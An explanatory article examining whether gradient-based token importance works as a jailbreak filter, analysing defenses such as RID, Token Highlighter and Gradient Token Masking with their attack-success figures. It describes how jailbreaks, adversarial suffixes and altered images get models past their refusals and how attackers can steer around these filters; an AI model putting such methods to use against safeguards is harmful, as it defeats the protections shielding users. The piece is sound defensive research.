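# Whether gradient-based token importance can be trusted as a safety filter in language models

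## What is gradient-based token importance, and what would a safety filter need from it?

Gradient-based token importance methods estimate how much each piece of a text contributed to a language model's output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The methods score each input token using the gradient, a set of partial derivatives that is also used to train such models. Researchers first used these scores, also called attribution or saliency, to explain the predictions of trained networks. More recently, some have built defenses on them. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) weakens the tokens in a prompt that have the largest gradients, to try to disarm an attack. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) applies the same kind of score against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker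 plants in a model during training. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses such scores to find an attacker's answers in the documents that a model retrieves.

### From a prompt to a gradient

A model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers, taken from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation, which is vector arithmetic that ends in a probability for each possible next token. Embeddings make it possible to take derivatives, which require inputs that can change by small amounts. An embedding can be moved a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", even though no word corresponds to that point.

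To compute a gradient, one has to pick an output to ask about. Call the chosen reply y and the embeddings of the prompt x₁ to xₙ. The usual loss is

L = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ),

which is small when the model would readily produce y and large when it would not. The designer of a filter might choose an agreeable opening sentence as y, on the theory that a model which begins by agreeing will go on to comply. The gradient of L with respect to xᵢ is then a vector as long as the embedding itself, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of xᵢ changes, with all else fixed. A different y gives different gradients, so a token has no gradient score in general, only a score for a particular reply.

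Gradient-based token importance is appealing largely because it is fast. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every token. Removing tokens and seeing how the output changes is more direct, but it is very slow when there are many inputs, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For a 500-token prompt, removing each token in turn takes 500 extra runs, and removing every possible pair takes about 125,000.

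### Two ways to turn a gradient into a score

The gradient for each token is a vector, but ranking tokens requires a single number for each. The gradient norm provides that number by measuring the vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early paper on text, interprets the size of the derivative as how sensitive the model's decision is to a change in the embedding. Because a length can't be negative, the norm doesn't distinguish words that push towards a prediction from words that push against it, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes.

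Gradient times input keeps the sign. It is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, and it comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation to a function near a point. If one sets the embedding xᵢ to zero, the approximation predicts that the loss will change by −xᵢ · ∇ᵢL, where ∇ᵢL is the gradient for token i. (Some versions discard the sign again. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, take the absolute value and rescale the scores so that they add up to one.)

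There is another route to the same number, which Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) took in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. Write the token as a one-hot vector z, with as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, a 1 at the token's own index j and a 0 everywhere else. The lookup becomes a sum over the rows w₁, w₂, … of the embedding table:

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_V w_V.

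Now differentiate the loss with respect to the token's own coordinate z_j. By the chain rule this is the gradient with respect to x, dotted with the derivative of x with respect to z_j, and the latter is just w_j. But w_j is the embedding of the token in question, that is, x itself. So

∂L/∂z_j = ∇ₓL · w_j = ∇ₓL · x,

which is gradient times input. One can picture z_j as a switch that is on when the token is present. The derivative gives the effect of turning the switch down very slightly from 1, while a filter that removes the token turns it all the way to 0.

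Gradient-based importance can work well on text that wasn't written to fool it, such as ordinary film reviews. Denil and colleagues ranked the sentences of such reviews by the corresponding derivative and gave the top fifth to a separate, much simpler classifier. The classifier identified the reviewer's sentiment correctly 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% when it had the full reviews and 73.20% when it had randomly chosen sentences.

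The choice between the two kinds of score also matters. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) used gradients to work out which source word a translation model had relied on for each word it produced, and measured the disagreement with a reference alignment. In a convolutional model for German and English, the average size of the gradient's entries gave an error rate of 35.3%, and gradient times input gave 26.8%. But in a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gradient size gave 43.7%, while gradient times input, which has the better mathematical basis, gave 77.4%. Averaging the gradients over several noisy copies of the input brought both of the Transformer's error rates to around 30%.

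### A case where the score is exactly right

Suppose a model computes the score 2a − b + 0.1c from three inputs, each equal to 1. The score is 1.1. Removing an input means setting it to 0, and its removal effect is the score before removal minus the score after.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Score after removal | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.9 | 2 |
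| b | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2.1 | −1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Gradient times input equals the removal effect in every row. It also gives the correct effect for combinations. For example, removing a and b together lowers the score by 2 − 1 = 1, to 0.1.

The gradient norm is already misleading here. Suppose the score measures a model's willingness to comply with a harmful request, so that b is a token that reduces it. A filter that deletes the two inputs with the largest gradient norms would delete a and b, leaving a score of 0.1. Deleting only a would have lowered the score to −0.9, so also deleting b undid part of that reduction.

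Gradients can also misrepresent how much each input contributed when the inputs differ in size. Ancona and colleagues give the example of final capital that equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly indicates that the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But the first investment produced $105,000 of the final sum, and the second only $10,000.

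Gradient times input can misstate an input's effect when the model is not linear. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of removing one input equals the input multiplied by its average gradient between zero and its actual value. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual value. This gives the exact effect in a linear model, where the gradient is constant, but may not in a language model. Partly for this reason, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline.

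Nonlinearity also means that the effect of one input can depend on the others. If a model's score is a times b and both equal 1, gradient times input gives each an importance of 1, and removing either one does lower the score by 1. But removing both also lowers it by 1, although their importances add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, like the other methods they compare, predicts the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A single number per input can't represent interactions, which matters for filters because they usually remove several tokens at a time.

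How far a real network departs from the linear case has to be measured. In the same study, a very shallow network that classified the sentiment of film reviews behaved almost linearly. Each word counted more or less independently of its context, and all the methods agreed. On a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an input's effect. Large language models depend on context for most of their abilities, so they seem unlikely to resemble the shallow network.

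### Three meanings of "importance"

Discussions of these scores tend to use one word, importance, for three different properties of a token: sensitivity, removal effect and semantic importance.

Sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the embedding. The gradient measures this, by definition.

The removal effect is the change in the output when a token is removed, and a filter that deletes tokens needs to know it. The effect depends on how the token is removed. Deleting it shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. Setting its embedding to zero keeps the position but gives the model a vector that may not correspond to any word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the position, but averages over all possible tokens there, weighted by how probable the model finds them in that context.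 Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability given the full prompt to its probability with the token averaged out. These methods can disagree on which token matters most, and even a perfect estimate of the effect of zeroing an embedding is only a guess at the effect of deleting the token.

A token's semantic importance is how much it matters to what the text means to a competent reader. If a prompt contains "Please summarize the contract below", then the contract, then a string of odd characters, a reader would call "contract" important and ignore the string. But deleting the word "contract" might change the model's reply very little, since the document is clearly a contract, while the string could change the reply completely if someone had searched for one that would.

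Designers of defenses often describe token importance in semantic terms. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), for example, scores tokens by matching them to their context, and uses the high-scoring ones to identify the user's intent. Its defense works worse when its scores are replaced with random ones. Hu and colleagues instead treat high-scoring tokens as suspicious. Either design could be sensible, but the shared name "importance" doesn't mean that one score can serve both purposes.

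Research on explanations also distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction Shilpika and colleagues trace to an earlier benchmark. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the passages people would mark, and faithful if it identifies what supports the model's prediction. On ordinary text, the two may coincide so often that nobody notices the difference. But attacks on language models exploit cases where people and models react differently to the same words, so it is risky to assume in those cases that a plausible explanation is also faithful.

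### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway; the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as an attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. Some jailbreaks are fluent text that works through its framing, such as a role for the model to play. Others use an adversarial suffix, a string that is usually gibberish to a reader. An optimization procedure finds the suffix by searching for text that makes an agreeable reply more likely, and this search often uses gradients too. Some suffixes work on many requests, and some also work on models other than the one the attacker used to find them.

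The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having drawn a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that judge errors can make equally vulnerable systems appear different. In one example, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems' replies. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that gibberish suffixes draw confused answers which judges wrongly count as successes. A filter that mangles prompts will also change the style of the replies, so part of any fall in ASR could come from changes in the judge's errors.

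### What a filter needs that an explanation does not

Someone reading a heat map of a film review can disregard it if it puts the most weight on a comma. A filter acts on the ranking without human review, so its errors affect the text that the model receives.

A safety filter also needs token importance to be right on hostile inputs. Good average performance on reviews or news articles is weak evidence of this, because an attacker chooses the prompt and can keep whichever version the filter handles worst. The gradient is an awkward tool for the defender, who needs to know what to remove from the prompt. It is a local score, meaning that it describes tiny changes around the actual input. Ancona and colleagues observe that local scores show how to alter an input to change the output, and they name constructing adversarial inputs as a practical use.

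The filter has to be right every time, or very nearly, because an attacker who can resend a prompt needs it to fail only once. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that, if tries are independent, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. With 50 replies per request at a highly random setting, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, though many of the requests were not really harmful. If a filter picks the same tokens each time, a misranked prompt stays misranked, so an attacker can keep resending it to get new replies.

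The filter must do all this without doing too much harm to the answers to ordinary prompts, which make up most of what a public model receives. NIST warns that defenses which modify the user's input may be expensive or reduce model performance, and Hu and colleagues chose to weaken tokens because earlier work had found that deleting them made answers to harmless questions considerably worse. A filter that always removes the top-scoring quarter of a prompt also removes a quarter of each recipe request or bug report, and if the score does find the words that the answer depends on, the filter removes those words.

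## How do existing filters choose tokens by gradient, and how much does the gradient contribute?

Filters that rank tokens by importance differ in which end of the ranking they act on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Mystery*, assume that a jailbreak buries a harmful question under a lot of other text. Their filter, Real Intentions Defense (RID), is meant to delete the least important tokens so that the question stands out and the model can refuse it. Hu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak works through a few influential tokens, which their filter, Token Highlighter, weakens. Both teams tested on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, small open chat models from 2023. Llama 2 resists most jailbreaks even without a defense, so a filter can make a larger difference on Vicuna.

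Both teams report large falls in attack success rate. But each filter does more than rank tokens by gradient, so these results are weak evidence of how much the ranking contributes. The ablations, which remove or replace one component, are better evidence.

### How RID works

RID runs the model twice on each prompt. In the first pass, the model follows an instruction to extract the user's actual question, restating it without the surrounding opinions. In the second, it answers the restated question, with a reminder about safety, ethics and legality added. With long jailbreaks, the restated question tended to include irrelevant material, so Li and colleagues added a stage that deletes parts of the prompt before extraction.

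The extraction instruction tells the model to print a fixed label before the question, and the deletion stage uses the negative log probability of that label as its loss. For each token of the user's prompt, RID takes the derivative of this loss with respect to the token's own one-hot entry. This is the derivative with respect to the switch z_j described earlier, so the score is gradient times input.

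If the prompt has n tokens, and the designer wants to delete a share p of them in s steps, each step removes

k = ⌊n · p / s⌋

tokens and then computes new gradients for the rest. In the worked example, a prompt of 69 tokens loses three tokens in each of three steps. Li and colleagues recommend a p between 0.01 and 0.15 and between 5 and 10 steps. The rounding matters at those settings. With p = 0.1 and ten steps, k is zero for every prompt under 100 tokens, so the algorithm as printed would delete nothing.

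The choice of loss is a little odd, because the label is identical for every prompt and the instruction asks for it explicitly. The loss therefore measures how readily the model follows a formatting instruction, and a word could carry most of the user's meaning while barely affecting it. Yet Li and colleagues justify the deletions by saying that words with smaller gradients have less impact on a sentence's meaning, which treats the loss's sensitivity to a word as the word's semantic importance.

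### A problem with the sign

The selection rule doesn't match its rationale either. Suppose three tokens have one-hot gradients of −4, −0.1 and +3. Deleting a token changes its one-hot entry from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate of the change in the loss is the negative of the gradient, which gives +4, +0.1 and −3 for these tokens.

| Token | One-hot gradient | Predicted change in loss if deleted | Rule that would delete it first |
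|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +4 | The printed algorithm |
| B | −0.1 | +0.1 | Least impact (the rationale) |
| C | +3 | −3 | Lowest loss (the stated objective) |

Deleting B fits the rationale, because B has the least effect in either direction. Deleting C fits the formal objective that Li and colleagues state, which is to minimize the loss. But the printed algorithm deletes the tokens with the largest values of the negative gradient. Those values are 4 for A, 0.1 for B and −3 for C, so it deletes A, the token whose removal should raise the loss the most.

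The sign may come from the attack literature. Li and colleagues say that GCG, a gradient-based attack, inspired their approach. GCG builds an adversarial suffix by searching for tokens to insert. Inserting a token turns its switch from 0 to 1, so the most negative gradient predicts the largest fall in the loss. Deleting a token turns its switch from 1 to 0, so the sign should flip. The phrase "smallest gradients" may also have contributed, since it could mean the gradients closest to zero or the most negative ones.

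This analysis applies to the algorithm as printed. Code often differs from a paper's pseudocode, and adding a single absolute value would make the program match the rationale. But if the experiments used the printed rule, RID deleted the tokens that most supported the extraction label, so its results are not evidence that deleting unimportant tokens helps.

### What deletion adds to RID

Li and colleagues tested RID against five kinds of attack. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt; and two sets of prompts based on manual designs, DeepInception and SAP30. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They also ran RID without its deletion stage. These are the ASRs on Vicuna:

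| Attack | No defense | Extraction only | Extraction and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 5% | 5% |

On average, extraction alone lowers the ASR from 91.8% to 3.4%, and adding deletion lowers it to 2.2%. So extraction, which includes a safety reminder and uses no gradients, provides about 99% of the improvement. The results for the first four attacks all come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 prompts for each. If so, deletion stopped two more GCG prompts and one more DeepInception prompt. On Llama 2, the average ASR falls from 12.4% without a defense to 1.2% with extraction and 0% with both.

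Some other measurements favor deletion. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's average on SAP30 fell from 1.38 to 1.12 with deletion, though the ASR didn't change. Li and colleagues also checked whether the restated question kept the intent of the original for 100 jailbreak prompts. On Vicuna, it did in 82% of cases without deletion and 90% with it. The figures were lower on Llama 2, at 54% without deletion and 51% with it, because the model often refused during the extraction step, which is a good outcome for a defense.

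Even these gains may have little to do with the gradient. Li and colleagues didn't compare RID with a version that deletes the same number of tokens at random, and adversarial suffixes might stop working when they lose almost any of their tokens. They came closest to testing the score when they varied the number of steps. With p fixed, harmfulness generally fell as the number of steps rose, which they attribute to recomputed gradients being more accurate. However, because of the rounding, more steps can also mean fewer deletions. A 150-token prompt with p = 0.1 loses 15 tokens in five steps but only 10 in ten.

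Deletion takes time, too. On Vicuna the average query took 4.46 seconds without a defense, 5.49 with extraction and 6.89 with deletion as well, so the deletion stage added more time than the extraction stage did. (These averages come from only ten queries.)

Li and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary prompts using 800 instructions from Just-Eval, a benchmark that rates answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The average rating fell from 4.344 to 4.217 on Vicuna and from 4.445 to 4.233 on Llama 2. Helpfulness fell more, by about a quarter of a point on each model, while factuality rose slightly. The benchmark results don't include the version without deletion, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from deletion. But in a separate test, overall performance fell noticeably once p reached 0.2, and larger values of p didn't make the replies much safer.

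### How Token Highlighter works

Token Highlighter asks more directly about compliance. Its loss is the negative log probability that the model replies "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Hu and colleagues chose it because many successful jailbreaks get the model to begin with a sentence of that kind. The filter then takes four steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, to get the gradient of the loss for each token in the prompt.
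2. Score each token by its gradient norm.
3. Select the top share α of the tokens.
4. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by β, a number between 0 and 1, and let the model answer the altered prompt.

Hu and colleagues set α to 0.25 for both models, and β to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2. The filter never checks whether a prompt is suspicious, so it weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt.

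The exact wording of the agreeable reply matters very little. Hu and colleagues tried two others, one of which was just "Here is", and the average ASR stayed between 14.2% and 14.5% on Vicuna and between 1.8% and 2.2% on Llama 2. The three replies are presumably similar enough that the filter selects many of the same tokens.

The selected tokens look sensible in the few examples that Hu and colleagues show. In three GCG prompts, all the selected tokens were in the adversarial suffix. In three prompts from TAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt, they included parts of the role-play and the instruction to begin with an agreeable sentence. In harmless requests, and in harmful requests without a jailbreak, they were mostly words and punctuation marks that signal a question or a command, such as "How", "Please" and the question mark. This fits a score that measures what makes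 the model start a helpful answer. It also means that the filter regularly weakens the words that signal a question in harmless prompts.

### What shrinking an embedding does to the loss

Soft removal replaces the embedding xᵢ with βxᵢ, which moves it by (β − 1)xᵢ. To first order, the loss changes by the dot product of this movement with the gradient:

ΔL ≈ (β − 1) xᵢ · ∇ᵢL.

The predicted change is (β − 1) times gradient times input. When β is 0, this becomes the earlier formula for setting an embedding to zero. When the filter shrinks several tokens, the total predicted change is the sum of the first-order changes for each token.

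But Token Highlighter ranks tokens by the gradient norm, and the norm only limits how large the predicted change can be. If θ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient, then

ΔL ≈ −(1 − β) ‖xᵢ‖ ‖∇ᵢL‖ cos θ,

and since cos θ lies between −1 and 1, the size of the change is at most (1 − β)‖xᵢ‖‖∇ᵢL‖. A token can have a huge gradient norm and a predicted change of zero, if the gradient is at right angles to the embedding. The norm's lack of a sign matters here too, because the defense wants the loss to rise, which makes the agreeable reply less likely.

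Here is an example with three tokens in two dimensions. Each has the embedding (1, 0), and β is 0.3.

| Token | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | −2.1 |
| C | (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | +1.4 |

If Token Highlighter is allowed to shrink two tokens, it picks A and B. Shrinking them should lower the loss by 2.1, which makes the agreeable reply more likely. Shrinking C would have made that reply less likely, but Token Highlighter doesn't pick C because it has the smallest gradient norm.

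In a real model the limit can be very loose, because directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's embeddings, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/64 in size. Gradients and embeddings aren't random, but the architecture gives another reason to expect small cosines between them. Each layer in a Llama-type model starts by rescaling its input to a standard length, so the first layer's attention step produces almost the same output for βxᵢ as for xᵢ. Shrinking an embedding works mainly because the model adds each layer's output to the original embedding, and a smaller embedding contributes less to that sum.

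The gradient norm may still be a good choice. First-order estimates can be far off over a step as big as 1 to 0.3, for example when an output has saturated. The norm also picks out the tokens where a change in the worst direction would matter most, and an optimized suffix may be so fragile that almost any disturbance to those tokens breaks it. Experiments would need to test whether that happens. Hu and colleagues compared the norm with random selection but not with gradient times input, the score their own operation suggests.

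### Gradient selection against random selection

The comparison with random selection is the best available evidence that gradients help a text filter. Hu and colleagues turned 100 harmful requests into jailbreaks with six methods: the four already mentioned, plus AIM, a fixed template written by a person, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of invented dialogues before the request. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the replies, and the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval to measure the effect on ordinary prompts. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

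The results for Vicuna are below. The last column uses the same gradient ranking with a weaker β.

| Vicuna | No defense | Random tokens | Gradient, β = 0.3 | Gradient, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 49% | 14% | 66% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 72% | 1% | 89% |
| PAIR | 48% | 50% | 27% | 48% |
| TAP | 63% | 55% | 38% | 60% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 29% | 0% | 7% |
| AIM | 85% | 75% | 5% | 88% |
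| Average ASR | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% | 59.7% |
| Win rate on ordinary prompts | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

Shrinking random tokens lowers the average attack success rate by 18 percentage points, and choosing the tokens by gradient lowers it by another 41. The average covers 600 attacks, so the 41-point difference is too large to be noise. The gradient ranking therefore contains some information about which tokens matter to these attacks.

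On Llama 2, ranking tokens by gradient makes almost no difference compared with choosing them at random. The average ASR is 11.5% without a defense (69 of 600 attacks), 3.0% with random tokens (18 attacks) and 1.8% with tokens chosen by gradient (11 attacks). GCG accounted for 50 of the 69 successful attacks on the undefended model, and shrinking random tokens already reduced its success rate from 50% to 3%. GCG's suffixes seem to stop working when almost anything disturbs them, which leaves little for a good ranking to add.

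The 41-point gap on Vicuna probably overstates the value of the ranking, because the gradient also picks tokens that matter more to ordinary answers. Random shrinking lowers the win rate by 2.9 points and gradient-based shrinking by 7.4. On Llama 2, the win rate is 76.3% without a defense, 77.5% with random tokens and 74.7% with the gradient. It would be fairer to compare the methods at settings where they do equal damage to ordinary answers, and the full results allow one rough comparison of this kind. With β at 0.4, gradient selection has a win rate of 75.1%, slightly better than random selection's 74.3%, and an ASR of 46.3% against 55.0%. At similar win rates, the gradient's advantage is therefore around 9 points. It might be larger at stronger settings, but testing this would require results for random selection at several values of β, and Hu and colleagues report only one.

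The results also depend heavily on β. With gradient selection on Vicuna, the average ASR rises from 14.2% at β = 0.3 to 46.3% at 0.4 and 59.7% at 0.5. For AIM, it jumps from 5% to 85% between 0.3 and 0.4, and 85% is no better than having no defense. At 0.5, the gradient-chosen tokens give less protection than random tokens did in the main comparison. Hu and colleagues chose 0.5 for Llama 2 to balance safety and win rate, but the same setting on Vicuna removes most of the protection. A developer with a new model can't know in advance where the threshold lies for attacks that don't exist yet.

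Changing more tokens doesn't solve this. With β at 0.3, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the ASR from 14.2% to 8.0%, but it also lowers the win rate from 69.8% to 58.8%. Raising α to 0.75 lowers the win rate further, to 46.4%, and the ASR rises slightly to 9.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that α and β may matter more than the choice of tokens for preserving performance on ordinary prompts.

Token Highlighter's strength over other defenses on Vicuna is its balance between a low ASR and a high win rate. Semantic Smoothing, which summarizes the prompt many times and combines the model's replies, has a slightly lower ASR of 13.2%, but its win rate is only 30.1%. Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector by the same team, keeps a win rate of 73.8%. The Token Highlighter paper's text gives Gradient Cuff an average ASR of 24.3%, but the figures for the six attacks average 40.8%, so Token Highlighter's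 lead is bigger than the text suggests. Token Highlighter also works well with Self Reminder, a defensive system prompt that alone has an ASR of 42.7% and a win rate of 68.4%. Adding Token Highlighter at β = 0.3 lowers the ASR to 2.3% and the win rate to 53.6%.

### Similar effects without the gradient

A follow-up paper, *Attention Slipping* (2025), suggests that such filters work because a jailbreak succeeds partly by drawing the model's attention away from the words that would trigger a refusal. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights the other tokens in a text as it processes each one. Hu, Chen and Ho measured how much attention the harmful request received when the model was about to start its reply, and divided this by the attention the same request received without a jailbreak around it. As a GCG attack progressed on Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, the median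 ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. They found the same pattern on three other models and with two other kinds of attack.

Token Highlighter partly reverses the shift. When they lowered β on the four models, attention to the request recovered and GCG's success rate fell. This is evidence that soft removal works on models newer than Vicuna and Llama 2. But the same thing happened with SmoothLLM, a defense that changes random characters in the prompt and doesn't use gradients. They then built a defense that concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens without scoring any by gradient, and it resisted jailbreaks about as well as Token Highlighter. So even if the explanation is right, ranking tokens by gradient is only one way to restore attention to the request, and possibly not the simplest.

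Other text filters use gradients in different ways, but there is less evidence that the gradients help. *GradShield*, a program by samxrl, scores tokens by attention weighted with the gradient of perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. It makes ten perturbed copies of the prompt by default. Its documentation describes how to measure the defense but gives no results. GradEC, an older method, uses gradients from a separate safety classifier to choose which tokens to erase.

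### Masking parts of an image

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these filters, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), which protects vision-language models from altered images. These models convert an image into a series of embeddings, called image tokens, and process them together with the text. An attacker can change the pixels to make the model produce a chosen output, such as a particular string or the user's private text. The altered image often looks normal to a person. GTM scores each image token and sets the highest-scoring 5% to zero.

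Unlike the designers of RID, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the attack depended on some image tokens more than others. They set a short run of consecutive image tokens to zero, measured the ASR, and repeated this for every position in the image. The attack still worked at most positions, but the ASR dropped sharply at a few. This test measures the effect of removing tokens directly, and its results support locality for these attacks. The results also make it less likely that random masking would work as well as GTM, although Zhang and colleagues didn't include random masking in their comparison of defenses.

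The next problem was which output to differentiate. One could take the gradient of the whole reply's log probability, but that is slow, so a natural shortcut is to use only the first token of the reply. Zhang and colleagues show why the shortcut can fail. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token t a raw score z_t. If π_t is the probability of t, the gradient for a particular first token τ is

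∇ log π_τ = ∇z_τ − Σ_t π_t ∇z_t.

If the model is almost certain to begin its reply with "I" for both the original picture and the attacked one, then π_τ is nearly 1, the sum nearly equals ∇z_τ, and the two terms almost cancel. The small remainder mostly reflects why the model begins with "I" and contains little information about the harmful words that come later. An attacker can cause this deliberately by choosing a target reply with an ordinary beginning.

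GTM therefore uses a quantity inside the model. Let h₁ be the vector in the last hidden layer from which the model predicts its first token. The score for image token j, with embedding eⱼ, is

sⱼ = ‖∇_{eⱼ} ‖h₁‖ ‖,

the gradient norm of the length of h₁. Computing it takes a single forward and backward pass and requires no guess about the attacker's aim.

Zhang and colleagues' score uses the length of a hidden vector, h₁, in place of the full loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the full loss would. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the loss for the rest of the attacker's reply changes fastest when h₁ moves along its own direction. If that is true, the length of h₁ is a good substitute for the loss, but they didn't measure it. The proof also assumes that the attack changes the image embeddings only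 slightly, while some of the attacks in the tests had no limit on the changes to the pixels.

The experiments suggest that the new score is a modest improvement. When the attacker's reply began differently from the normal one, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.91% with both GTM and the first-token shortcut. When the two replies began with the same token, the ASR was 30.91% with the shortcut and 24.55% with GTM. The shortcut therefore failed less completely than one might expect from the theory, and GTM prevented only a small part of the remaining attacks. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain on JPS, a recent attack that steers the start of the reply, where the ASR was 97.69% without a defense, 31.54% with the shortcut and 20.19% with GTM.

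When attackers don't take the defense into account, GTM works very well against attacks that act through the image alone. One set of attacks, with five different aims, succeeded on average 90.5% to 99.6% of the time against three undefended models, and 0% to 1.6% of the time with GTM. For jailbreaks through the image, GTM reduced the ASR from 68–97% to below 1%. It is less effective when the attack alters both the image and the text. It reduced the ASR from 30.9% to 20.9% for one such attack, from 98.2% to 24.6% for another, and from 99.1% to 10.0% for JPS. GTM doesn't change the text tokens, so it can't remove the part of the attack they carry.

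GTM also adds little delay, raising the average time per query from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, whereas a competing defense with similar results on image jailbreaks took 25.35 seconds. Its effect on ordinary use is less clear. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of performance on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, as virtually nil. In a later test on Qwen2-VL-7B, however, the MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and accuracy on a benchmark that requires finding very small objects in large pictures fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. They had worried that masking would be especially harmful on the second benchmark, since a small object might depend on a few tokens just as an attack does, but the relative drop was about 9% on both. That is a substantial loss from masking 5% of the image tokens.

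## Does a small gradient mean that a token can be removed without effect?

Both kinds of filter rely on tokens with small gradients having small effects. Deleting low-gradient tokens works only if the prompt doesn't need them, and weakening high-gradient tokens works only if the attack isn't in the rest. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the actual prompt, and removing a token is a large change.

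*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) uses ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, which means that the output depends on the input but no longer responds to small changes in it.

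Soft removal can fail here too. Multiplying x by 0.5 moves it from 2 to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, while multiplying it by 0.3 moves it to 0.6 and lowers the output to 0.6. Token Highlighter's results show a similar threshold, with protection against the AIM template almost disappearing when β rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Saturation is one possible explanation.

### Redundant tokens

A token can also have a zero gradient because another token does the same job. Take two inputs, each 1 when its token is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

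F = a + b − ab.

F is 1 if at least one of the tokens is present. Its gradient is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b.

| Tokens present | F | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With both tokens present, the gradient for each is 0. This matches the effect of deleting either token alone, which leaves F unchanged, but deleting both lowers F from 1 to 0.

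Recomputing the gradients after each deletion avoids this mistake. Suppose a third token, c, contributes 0.2 to the output, for a total of 1.2, and a filter deletes the two tokens with the smallest gradients. If it computes the gradients once, it deletes a and b, and the output falls to 0.2. If it deletes a and then recomputes, the gradient for b has risen to 1, so it deletes c instead and the output falls only to 1. This is a good reason for RID to delete in several steps, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that more steps generally made the replies less harmful, although rounding also changed how many tokens RID deleted. Deleting several tokens per step can still cause the mistake, because three interchangeable tokens all have a gradient of zero, and a step that deletes three tokens can remove them all.

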